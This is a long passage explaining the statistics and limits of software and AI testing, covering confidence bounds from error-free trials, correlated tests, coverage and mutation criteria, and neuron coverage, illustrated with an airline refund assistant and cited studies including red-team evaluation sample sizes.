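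The uniform prior gives a 50 percent chance that the rule is wrong more than half the time, which few people would believe of a rule copied from the airline's own fare policy. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there have been no failures. For the contrast agent, priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give 95 percent limits from almost zero up to 1.8 percent. They prefer a prior based on what is already known. Its average is the old agent's risk, and it gives a 95 percent chance that the new agent is at most five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, this prior gives a limit of 0.11 percent instead of 1.8 percent.

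They also show that a cautious limit can mislead when used in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. With the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent. With their best estimate, 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3 percent. The limit made the disorder look less likely because it set the false-positive rate higher.

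### How much should a clean result change someone's mind?

The likelihood ratio compares how plausible two error rates are by dividing the probability of the test result under one by its probability under the other. A ratio near 1 means the result barely helps distinguish them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI. Suppose the AI produces no harmful output in response to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. The chance of this result is 59 percent if the AI's true rate of harmful outputs is 0.1 percent, and 77 percent if the rate is 0.05 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50 to 44 percent.

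The same clean result is much stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If the two candidate rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, it lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. Kaur calculates that testers need 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold from a rate of 1 percent toward half that rate, 4,602 if the higher rate is 0.1 percent, and 46,049 if it is 0.01 percent.

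Kaur works for a security company, APIsec, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's data. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. It follows the 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and anyone can check the figures with a calculator.

For the refund rule, 3,000 clean tests give a likelihood ratio of 0.22 for an error rate of 0.1 percent against one of 0.05 percent. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one an 18 percent chance. This is consistent with the 95 percent limit because a perfect record is unlikely at both rates, with a probability of about 5 percent at the higher rate and 22 percent at the lower.

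Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. When the candidate rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, one harmful output in 520 prompts raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 61 percent, more than a clean result lowers it. When the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, a clean result shifts the probability more than a single failure does. Both results then make the lower rate more probable, because a rate of 1 percent would produce about five harmful outputs on average.

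Testers can get more evidence from each test by choosing tests that a bad system would probably fail and a good one would probably pass. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team fails, that failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1 percent case. A team that succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds provides no evidence when it fails. Testers need to know both rates to use this method, and the rate for safe models is especially hard to measure.

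### Very low error rates

Engineers met the limits of testing in aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that a system on a civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

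For software that runs continuously, they use Bayesian reasoning to show that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer had no useful prior beliefs, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer would therefore have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that it will run for another billion.

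Prior beliefs can make up for limited testing, but then nearly all the confidence comes from those beliefs. In another example, the observer wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand. With the priors Littlewood and Strigini tried, the observer had to give the million-hour run a 46 to 50 percent chance before any testing, so the thousand hours raised that chance by at most about four percentage points.

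In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

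These times are so long partly because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs per second and the tests run at the same speed. Butler and Finelli show that testing takes much less time for a system that receives few inputs and allows quick tests. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 1.3 years. They add that slow systems usually need longer for each input, so the real saving would be smaller.

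Extrapolation is easier to justify for a refund assistant than for a flight computer, because the airline can run many simulated conversations at once and can tolerate some wrong predictions. Three million simulated conversations without a wrong prediction would give a limit of one in a million. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very large numbers of simulated tests feasible. They had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others often said they had. As the number of tests grows, however, doubts about the test equipment and about how each result is judged come to matter more than the shortage of tests.

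### What earlier evidence adds

Few people can state a full prior for an error rate, but many could defend a single statement about it. An analyst might say, for example, that because similar rules for earlier assistants did well, this rule has a 75 percent chance of an error rate of 0.01 percent or less. Many different priors fit this statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the tests. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and Salako and Zhao review it in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

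Suppose the analyst wants to show that the error rate is no more than 0.1 percent. The most pessimistic prior that fits the statement puts 75 percent of its probability on an error rate of exactly 0.01 percent, the worst value the statement allows for that share. It puts the other 25 percent just above 0.1 percent, where the claim is false but a perfect record is as likely as a false claim can make it. After 3,000 correct predictions, the confidence is

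0.75 × 0.9999^3,000 / (0.75 × 0.9999^3,000 + 0.25 × 0.999^3,000) ≈ 98 percent.

If the earlier evidence supported only 10 percent confidence instead of 75, the same tests would leave the analyst 62 percent confident. Earlier evidence also does little to make up for having too few tests to support a strict claim. If the analyst starts at 75 percent and wants to show an error rate of no more than 0.02 percent, the 3,000 tests raise the confidence only to 80 percent.

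The starting figure therefore needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini considered the argument that a product is reliable because the same development method has always produced reliable products. If the method has succeeded all n times, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An analyst whose last five rules all met the airline's standard could claim a 6 in 7 chance that the next one will too, but only if the new assistant is as predictable as the old ones. For software, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity.

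### When the tests are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each test is a separate draw from the input distribution. Suppose the airline instead takes 120 past enquiries and has a language model reword each one 25 times. It then has 3,000 conversations, but if the refund rule is right about one version of an enquiry, it will probably be right about the other 24.

Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Kaur points out that even weak correlation matters. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 880 independent ones and the limit rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 percent. If all the versions of an enquiry always gave the same result, the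 airline would effectively have only 120 tests and a limit of 2.5 percent. The correction is approximate, and for published results Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the clusters directly.

Kaur found an example of the problem in Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Testers flagged four of 328 prompts, but they had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The report gives the share of prompts with a problem but not the share of responses, which matters more to users because each user receives a response. For one flagged prompt, about half of the sampled responses were affected, so the responses to a single prompt were neither identical nor independent.

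The whole set of tests can also be correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies a model with two unknown quantities, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, successes and failures come in runs. In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would then have a 99.9 percent chance of passing every test, however many were run.

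The possibility that the tests are like this matters even if the analyst thinks it unlikely. The next table applies Salako and Zhao's conservative method to the refund rule. The analyst again begins with 75 percent confidence that the error rate is 0.01 percent or less and wants to show that it is no more than 0.1 percent. In the last column, the analyst also allows for a 5 percent chance that the results are positively correlated.

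| Correct predictions, no misses | Lowest confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With some doubt about whether the tests are independent, confidence rises to about 90 percent and then falls towards zero as more predictions come true. If the tests are independent, a rule with an error rate of 0.01 percent has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without an error. If the tests all share one outcome, even a rule with a higher error rate is almost certain to have a perfect record. A longer perfect record is therefore stronger evidence that the tests share an outcome. Salako and Zhao suggest that this could happen in practice if the tests are easier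 than real use or if the procedure that judges the results overlooks failures.

These worst-case figures fall so far because the analyst has said nothing about error rates well below 0.01 percent. If the 75 percent were the probability that the rule never misses, the confidence would level off at about 94 percent instead of falling. Salako and Zhao consider such a belief reasonable for a nuclear protection system simple enough to contain no faults, but not for a self-driving car's software. It would also be hard to defend for an assistant that samples its words at random.

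A few isolated failures can give more confidence than none, because they show that the tests do not all share one outcome and that the judge can recognise a failure. The airline could check the judge without waiting for a failure by inserting some conversations with a deliberately wrong refund and seeing whether the test procedure reports them. This would not check whether the tests are independent.

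### The judge, the version and the mix of cases

If the judge notices each miss with probability q, recorded misses occur at a rate of qε, so a perfect record limits the true error rate to 3/(qn). A judge that catches half of the refund rule's misses therefore doubles the limit to 0.2 percent. If the judge can never recognise one kind of miss, such as a refund that the assistant pays as a travel credit, the tests place no limit on how often that kind occurs. A long perfect record also can't rule out a judge that reports every prediction as correct. If there was a 1 percent chance of this before testing, the record raises that chance slightly.

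Testers can check predictions about refunds against the booking database, but a tired employee or another language model may have to judge a prediction such as "the assistant will be polite", and testers need to measure that judge's error rate first.

The AI also has to stay the same, including its instructions and tools. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the program, so a good record before the repair does not guarantee a good one afterwards. If the airline changes the assistant every month, it can add last month's tests to this month's only by assuming that the change did not affect refunds.

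The bound applies only to the input distribution that the tests sampled, so tests on 3,000 conversations from a quiet March don't limit the error rate during a week of storms.

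## Does covering more of a program with tests justify trusting the rest?

A random sample of March conversations leaves out whatever was absent or very rare in March. Software engineers have long faced a similar gap, and one solution is to choose tests that together exercise every part of a program. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists the parts to exercise and scores a test suite (a set of tests) by the share it exercises. If a suite runs every line of an airline's refund program without an error, people may think they can trust the program on untested bookings. Whether they are right depends on how much testing a part with one input shows about what it does with others.

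### What the criteria count

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produces. Every "if" has two outcomes, so full branch coverage requires its condition to be true at least once and false at least once during testing. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey, explains that a suite with full branch coverage always has full statement coverage too. Full statement coverage doesn't guarantee full branch coverage, because a single test in which an "if" condition is true may run every statement in the program without showing what happens when the condition is false.

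Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, looks inside decisions that combine several conditions. Suppose the airline also has an ordinary refund program, with no AI in it, that pays a refund if the ticket is refundable or the airline cancelled the flight. Two bookings on flights that ran normally, one refundable and one not, cover both outcomes of this decision without ever trying a cancellation. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same. Three bookings are enough here:

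| Ticket refundable? | Airline cancelled? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the type of ticket, and the lower two rows differ only in whether the airline cancelled.

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small alteration, such as a different constant or a reversed condition. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input. For example, if a loop counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10, a mutant that stops when the counter is 10 or more is equivalent. No tool can recognise every equivalent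 mutant, so researchers often assume that a mutant is equivalent if none of the available tests kills it.

A high mutation score is harder to get than a high coverage score, because a test that runs a statement and ignores the result counts towards statement coverage but kills no mutants. But even a perfect mutation score only shows that the tests can detect the small changes the tool made. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) treat passing tests as showing that a program is correct only if the program is "not pathological", which roughly means that a competent programmer wrote it and came close to a correct version.

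### A fault that full branch coverage misses

Suppose the airline's refund program contains these lines, where x is the number of passengers to whom the airline owes money:

```
x = number of passengers
if the customer paid with points:
    x = 0
if the customer wants the refund split:
    share = refund / x
```

The airline runs two tests. In one, the customer paid with points and does not want the refund split. In the other, the customer paid by card and wants it split. Both tests pass, and because each condition is true in one test and false in the other, statement and branch coverage are both 100 percent. But neither test covers a customer who paid with points and wants the refund split, and in that case the program will divide by zero.

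To catch this fault reliably, testers would need path coverage, which requires a test for every route through the program. This program has only four routes, but one with 30 such decisions in a row has 2^30, or about a billion, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a program with loops can have infinitely many. Even path coverage can miss faults. A program that doubles a number when it should square it has only one path, and a test with the number 2 covers that path and gives the right answer, 4.

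None of these criteria can count code that the programmer forgot to write. If the refund program had no exception for cancelled flights, its tests could score 100 percent on every criterion without including a cancelled flight. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe such "missing logic" as the most common mistake programmers make. They recommend looking for it with tests based on the specification, which lists the exception even if the code does not.

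The refund assistant poses a further problem because its language model runs much the same code for every conversation, rather than deciding refunds through a list of written conditions. A single test could cover nearly all of that code, so researchers have tried counting other parts, such as the network units that a test activates.

### When one test is enough for a whole class

In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that tests can show a program has no errors if the criterion for choosing them is reliable and valid. A criterion is *reliable* if the test suites that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one of the suites that satisfy it fails.

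The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a suite that satisfies the criterion passes, but the program is wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, some other suite that satisfies it must fail. Because it is also reliable, every suite that satisfies it must then fail, including the one that passed. The program must therefore be correct.

It is hard to know that a criterion is both reliable and valid. Zhu and colleagues report that William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties for programs in general. Weyuker and Ostrand found in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980) that every criterion has at least one of the two for any given program, so having just one gives little reason to trust a program that passes. For example, the criterion "test the number 7 and nothing else" is reliable, because only one suite satisfies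 it. The criterion "test any one input" is valid, because the tester might choose an input on which the program fails.

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed applying the idea to one class of inputs at a time. They called a class *revealing* if a failure on any of its inputs means failure on all of them. Hamlet and Taylor call such a class *homogeneous*. If testers could divide all possible inputs into homogeneous classes, one test from each class would be enough. The assumption that all inputs in a class behave the same way would justify extrapolating from a tested input to an untested one in that class.

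A class of inputs is homogeneous for the refund rule if the rule predicts all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly. If all requests to refund a refundable ticket form such a class, one correct prediction in English is enough to trust the rule in Portuguese. If the assistant misreads some Portuguese requests, the class is not homogeneous, but no number of correct predictions in English would reveal this. A perfect record on part of a class therefore can't prove that the class is homogeneous, although a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions would disprove it.

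With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes establish by reading the code that untested cases are handled the same way as tested ones. Suppose the refund decision is a single line of code that uses only two facts about a booking, whether the ticket is refundable and whether the airline cancelled the flight. The passenger's name, language and destination then can't affect the decision, and four tests, one for each combination, cover every possible booking. Most of the evidence comes from the code, which shows that nothing else affects the decision. Any word in a conversation may affect a language model's reply, so an engineer can't rule out the influence of the passenger's language in the same way.

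Hamlet and Taylor show that perfectly homogeneous classes of inputs are of little use for testing. Their example is a program that reads the lengths of a triangle's sides and prints its type. They put two inputs in the same class if both have the same correct answer and the program prints the same answer for both. Each class is then homogeneous by definition. The program is right about every triangle in the class "equilateral, and the program prints *equilateral*", and wrong about every triangle in the class "equilateral, but the program prints *isosceles*".

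The program is correct if all the classes with wrong answers are empty. A tester who tries sides of 5, 5 and 5 and gets the right answer has shown only that one of the good classes is not empty. To show that the bad classes are empty, the tester would need a proof from the code, which would make the tests unnecessary. If the classes are less than perfect, any of them may contain both successes and failures, so one success does not guarantee another. A tester can always define a perfect class for a fault after finding it, but Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

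### One test of every kind, or a random sample?

In practice, testers use partition testing, which means dividing the inputs into classes they hope are nearly homogeneous and taking a few tests from each. They can base the classes on the code, the specification or the programmers' worries. Hamlet and Taylor compared partition testing with the same number of random tests, starting with the chance of finding at least one failure.

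If a program fails on a share θ of inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If testers instead divide the inputs into K classes with failure rates θ₁ to θ_K and run one test in each class, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_K).

When all classes are equally common, partition testing has its greatest advantage over random testing if all the failures fall in one class. With 50 classes and an overall failure rate of 0.1 percent, the failure rate in that class is 5 percent. One test per class then has a 5 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 4.9 percent for 50 random tests. If the overall failure rate is 1 percent, the chances are 50 and 39 percent. The advantage becomes large only when the number of classes is close to 1 divided by the overall failure rate, which is a very large number for reliable software.

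Hamlet and Taylor also simulated classes of different sizes, building on earlier work by Duran and Ntafos. Random testing was at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing in every variation of that model. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests from separate classes. Partition testing gained much more from concentrating tests where failures were likely than from making the classes more homogeneous. It therefore finds more failures than random testing mainly when the testers already have a good idea of where failures are likely.

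When the aim is to estimate an error rate, covering every class adds even less. Suppose the analyst sorts March enquiries into 50 equally common classes, tests one enquiry from each, and predicts all 50 correctly. The 95 percent limit on the rule's error rate is still about 6 percent, the same as for 50 random conversations. If the classes are not equally common, the result can be very misleading. Suppose one class makes up 90 percent of enquiries, and the rule is wrong about a fifth of these and right about everything else, so its error rate is 18 percent. Testing one enquiry from each class would give a perfect record four times in five, whereas testing 50 random conversations would do so about once in 20,000.

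Hamlet and Taylor describe this as a difference between two aims. Testers looking for failures should choose strange inputs that are likely to cause trouble. Testers who want to know how well a program will work in everyday use need inputs that resemble that use, and these may seldom cause a failure. Once programmers have fixed the faults that the strange inputs revealed, there is little reason to think passing those tests again means much.

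Deliberately chosen tests are still better for some purposes. Hamlet and Taylor consider partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up in a random sample. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) gives a procedure in which an engineer analyses a program's specification and a tool then generates descriptions of the tests to run. An engineer who analysed the airline's refund policy this way would find the exception for cancelled flights and test it. The two refund rules that fit all 3,000 March conversations give different answers for a non-refundable ticket on a cancelled flight, so a single conversation about such a ticket would contradict at least one of the rules.

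### Does higher coverage mean finding more faults?

Even if coverage can't give an error rate, suites with higher coverage might detect more faults, which would be some reason to prefer well-covered software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, and Joda Time, which handles dates and times. From the tests written by each program's developers, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on, up to 3,000 for the programs that had enough), for a total of 31,000 suites. Instead of real faults, they used mutants, which are copies of a program with a small change made to the code.

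They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which compares rankings. τ is the probability that, of two suites picked at random, the one with higher coverage kills more mutants, minus the probability that it kills fewer. A τ of 0.8 therefore means coverage ranks about 90 percent of pairs correctly, and a τ of zero means it does no better than a coin toss.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of all sizes, τ between coverage and effectiveness was between 0.79 and 0.95 for every program. But a suite of 1,000 tests will both run more code and kill more mutants than a suite of ten, so this correlation might reflect only the number of tests. They therefore also compared suites of the same size. For Joda Time, τ fell from between 0.80 and 0.85 to about zero. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful. Overall, the correlations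 were low to moderate among suites of the same size.

The researchers also looked at only the mutants in code that each suite ran, and calculated the share of these that the suite killed. This measure is closer to the question of extrapolation because it shows how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach. Its correlation with coverage was generally low among suites of the same size. For the database program HSQLDB, it was negative (−0.35) even when the researchers ignored size, because the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of extra code but killed few of the mutants in it.

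Stronger coverage criteria made almost no difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured statement coverage, branch coverage and a demanding criterion similar to MC/DC, and the suites ranked in nearly the same order on all three. The aviation standard DO-178B requires full MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, and they suggest that this may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data are weak evidence for this, because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage and fault detection are related only when coverage is very high. Designing tests to satisfy MC/DC is also very different from drawing them at random.

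Using mutants adds some uncertainty. The researchers assumed that any mutant a program's complete set of tests failed to kill was equivalent to the original program, which removed 35 percent of the mutants for Apache POI. Some of these were probably detectable faults that the developers' tests had missed.

### The dispute over suite size

*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), from the same conference, seemed to find the opposite. It compared different projects instead of different suites for one program, measuring the coverage and mutation score of the existing tests in more than 200 open-source Java projects. Statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than branch or path coverage did (τ = 0.82). On average, the mutation score was about 0.87 times the statement coverage. Adding project size, which closely tracked test suite size,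 did not improve the prediction.

They also report that coverage explained 94 percent of the variation in mutation scores (R² = 0.94). This figure is inflated because they forced the fitted line through zero. R² then measures how much better the line does than predicting a score of zero for every project, which is a very low standard. Among the 41 projects with at least 80 percent statement coverage, R² was still 0.95, but the rank correlation τ had fallen to 0.46, so coverage was much less useful for ranking projects whose tests covered most of their code.

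Part of the correlation across projects also follows from arithmetic. A test can't kill a mutant in code it never runs, so a suite that covers 20 percent of a program can kill only about 20 percent of the mutants, however good its tests are. Gopinath and colleagues explain their result with a simple model in which tests detect every mutant they reach and each statement has the same number of mutants, so the mutation score equals the statement coverage. Projects ranging from almost untested to thoroughly tested will therefore show a strong correlation between coverage and mutation score.

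The two studies asked different questions. A buyer choosing between two programs can learn something from their coverage, even if coverage predicts fault detection only because projects with more coverage have more tests. But a manager who requires developers to reach 90 percent coverage wants to know whether raising it will cause them to find more faults, which a correlation across projects doesn't show.

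Six years later, an author from each study joined six colleagues to re-examine the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, because it is not a confounder, or common cause, of coverage and fault detection. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature, reproduce a bug or raise coverage, and the number of tests follows from those goals rather than from a target size. If aiming for coverage leads developers to write more tests, and those tests find faults, comparing only suites of equal size leaves out much of the benefit of aiming for coverage.

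They also object to how some studies of real faults use correlations. A suite either finds a particular fault or does not, and the usual correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score can't exceed about 0.8. If 90 percent of suites find the fault, the maximum is 0.58. In the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests reveal one of the faults. About 91 percent of random suites containing a tenth of the tests include at least one of those 23, and so find the fault whatever their mutation score. A low correlation in such a case may reflect how easy the fault is to find more than how good the criterion is. This objection doesn't explain the result for Joda Time, because Inozemtseva and Holmes gave each suite a score based on thousands of mutants, not a yes-or-no result for one fault.

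Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults from a public collection of bugs in Java programs. For each fault, they picked tests at random from those the developers had written, keeping each one only if it increased coverage, until the selected tests covered everything the full set did. They did the same with mutants, keeping a test only if it detected a mutant that the tests already kept had missed. They repeated each procedure 100 times. At every step, they compared the selected tests with a purely random selection of the same size.

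Choosing tests by coverage or by mutants found more faults on average than choosing the same number at random. Until the tests reached full coverage, coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, but the many mutants still undetected could. Selecting by coverage first and then by mutants worked best. Suites that detected every mutant found more faults than suites with full coverage, but they were also substantially larger. When the researchers cut a suite that detected a fault down to the tests needed for full coverage, it often no longer detected the fault. Most suites that they cut down using mutants still did.

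Coverage can therefore help someone decide which test to add next, even though it is a poor measure of a finished suite's quality. Low coverage means that much of the program never ran during testing, so the tests provide no direct evidence about how that code behaves. High coverage shows that most of the program ran at least once, but not that it works with other inputs or when its parts run in other combinations, or that the tests would have detected a failure.

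### When AI writes the program and the tests

Most of these studies used programs and tests written by people. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied faults in Python programs written by five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote 233,300 short programs, half of them from deliberately flawed descriptions, and 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded the faults that were easy to find and kept the hardest one for each task and model. This left 6,066 programs, each of which failed fewer than a quarter of the tests used to select it.

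A language model then wrote a new pool of tests, and the researchers selected suites from it by statement coverage, branch coverage or mutants. They counted a fault as *triggered* if a test made the faulty program give a different result from a correct one, and as *detected* if the test also reported that result as wrong. On average, suites selected by statement coverage triggered 32.9 percent of the faults, those selected by branch coverage 38.9 percent and those selected by mutants 32.2 percent, but the suites detected only about 1 to 2 percent.

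The triggering rates are low partly because the faults were chosen to be hard. They don't show that coverage is a poor guide to AI-written faults in general, many of which almost any test would reveal. The programs were also short, and the models that wrote them were not the strongest available. But these choices don't explain why the tests missed nearly all of the faults they triggered. The tests missed those faults because their expected answers were wrong. Earlier research had found that a language model shown a faulty program tends to assume the program's behavior is correct.

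Hamidi and colleagues tried to correct this by hiding the program and asking the model to work out the expected answers from the task description alone. For test suites selected using mutants, fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1 percent to 28.6 percent in the best case, but most faults still went undetected.

If an analyst works out what the refund rule "would have predicted" only after reading the assistant's reply, they are copying the expected answers in the same way, and they can test every kind of enquiry without recording a wrong prediction.

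### Finding faults and predicting behaviour

Testing can reveal both faults in a program and errors in a person's predictions about it, but finding more faults doesn't necessarily improve the predictions. Suppose one fault affects one customer in a hundred and another affects one in a million. A test suite that finds only the rare fault gets the same fault-detection score as one that finds only the common fault. But if a person predicts that the program will follow its specification, fixing the common fault prevents 10,000 times as many wrong predictions as fixing the rare one.

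A fault can also remain without causing misses, like the voucher refusals the analyst had added to the refund rule. A test with a voucher helps both the tester and the analyst, but only the analyst needs to know how common voucher payments are, because the error rate depends on it.

An analyst can adapt mutation testing to a predictive model by altering the rule instead of the program, then checking whether the test record distinguishes the altered rule from the original. The March conversations rule out "refund every ticket", because the assistant refused many requests. They don't rule out the version with an exception for cancelled flights, so the analyst knows to test cancelled flights next. Like code coverage, which can't reveal a condition the programmer never wrote, this method can't reveal a condition the analyst has never thought of.

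## Does neuron coverage show that a network has been tested enough?

A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it learns from training data, so a test that runs all of its code shows very little. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks, and a single input was enough for most.

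They proposed counting parts of the network instead. A network consists of layers of units, which researchers also call neurons. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer on. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test drives above a threshold t:

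NC(T, t) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where T is the set of tests, N is the set of units, and out(n, x) is the output of unit n on input x. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered between 0.3 and 33 percent of the units, depending on the network.

The score depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-unit network in which the same outputs count as 67 percent coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17 percent with a threshold of 0.75. Researchers have used both thresholds and several in between.

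Pei and colleagues justify neuron coverage by analogy with a program that has a bug in a rarely run branch. They imagine a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A photograph of a clown might activate both, and the network might then classify the clown as a car. Random test photographs would seldom include a clown, so the error would go unnoticed.

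The example also shows that neuron coverage can miss combinations of units. An ordinary face activates the nose unit and a red car activates the red unit, so these two photographs cover both units without showing a clown. Branch coverage missed the fault in the split refund for the same reason. But testing every combination isn't feasible. One small network that Pei and colleagues used to read handwritten digits has 268 units, which gives more than 10^80 patterns of active and inactive units. Many of these patterns may be impossible, but no test suite could try more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

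### Full coverage of a two-unit network

Even in a tiny network, full coverage can miss a simple fault. Take the network

f(x) = max(0, x) − 5·max(0, x − 10),

which has two units, and count a unit as covered if some test gives it an output above zero. Suppose someone has noticed that the network returns inputs such as 2, 5 and 8 unchanged, and predicts that positive inputs always give positive outputs. They test this with x = 11. One unit outputs 11, the other outputs 1, and the network returns 11 − 5 = 6, as predicted. Both units are active, so this single test gives 100 percent coverage.

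The prediction still fails for every input of 12.5 or more. Above 10, f(x) equals 50 − 4x, which reaches zero at 12.5 and is negative beyond that. An input of 20 gives −30. The test at 11 activated the unit responsible, but too weakly to make the output negative.

A further test at 12 gives 2, and this drop from 6 is a warning. Someone who knows the formula could work out the rest from these two results, because the network has no other unit that could switch on and bend the line again. Their confidence would come from reading the formula and not from the coverage score, as with the refund program whose decision is a single line of code. Reading the formula is not practical for a network with millions of units.

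### Finer ways of counting

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how strongly each unit responds. They record every unit's lowest and highest output on the training data and divide the range between them into k equal sections. The share of all sections that the tests reach is called *k-multisection neuron coverage*. They also measure *strong neuron activation coverage*, the share of units that some test drives above their training maximum, and *neuron boundary coverage*, which counts outputs below the minimum as well.

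Suppose the training inputs for the two-unit network ran from 0 to 12, so that one unit's outputs ranged from 0 to 12 and the other's from 0 to 2. The table gives a set of tests that reaches 100 percent on each of three criteria.

| Criterion | Tests | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Multisection coverage, four sections per unit | 1, 4, 7, 10.75, 11.25, 11.75 | 1, 4, 7, 7, 5, 3 |
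| Strong neuron activation coverage | 12.2 | 1.2 |

Every output is positive, so all three test suites support the false prediction. Neither unit can output less than zero, so no test can go below the training minimum, and neuron boundary coverage can't exceed 50 percent however long the testing continues.

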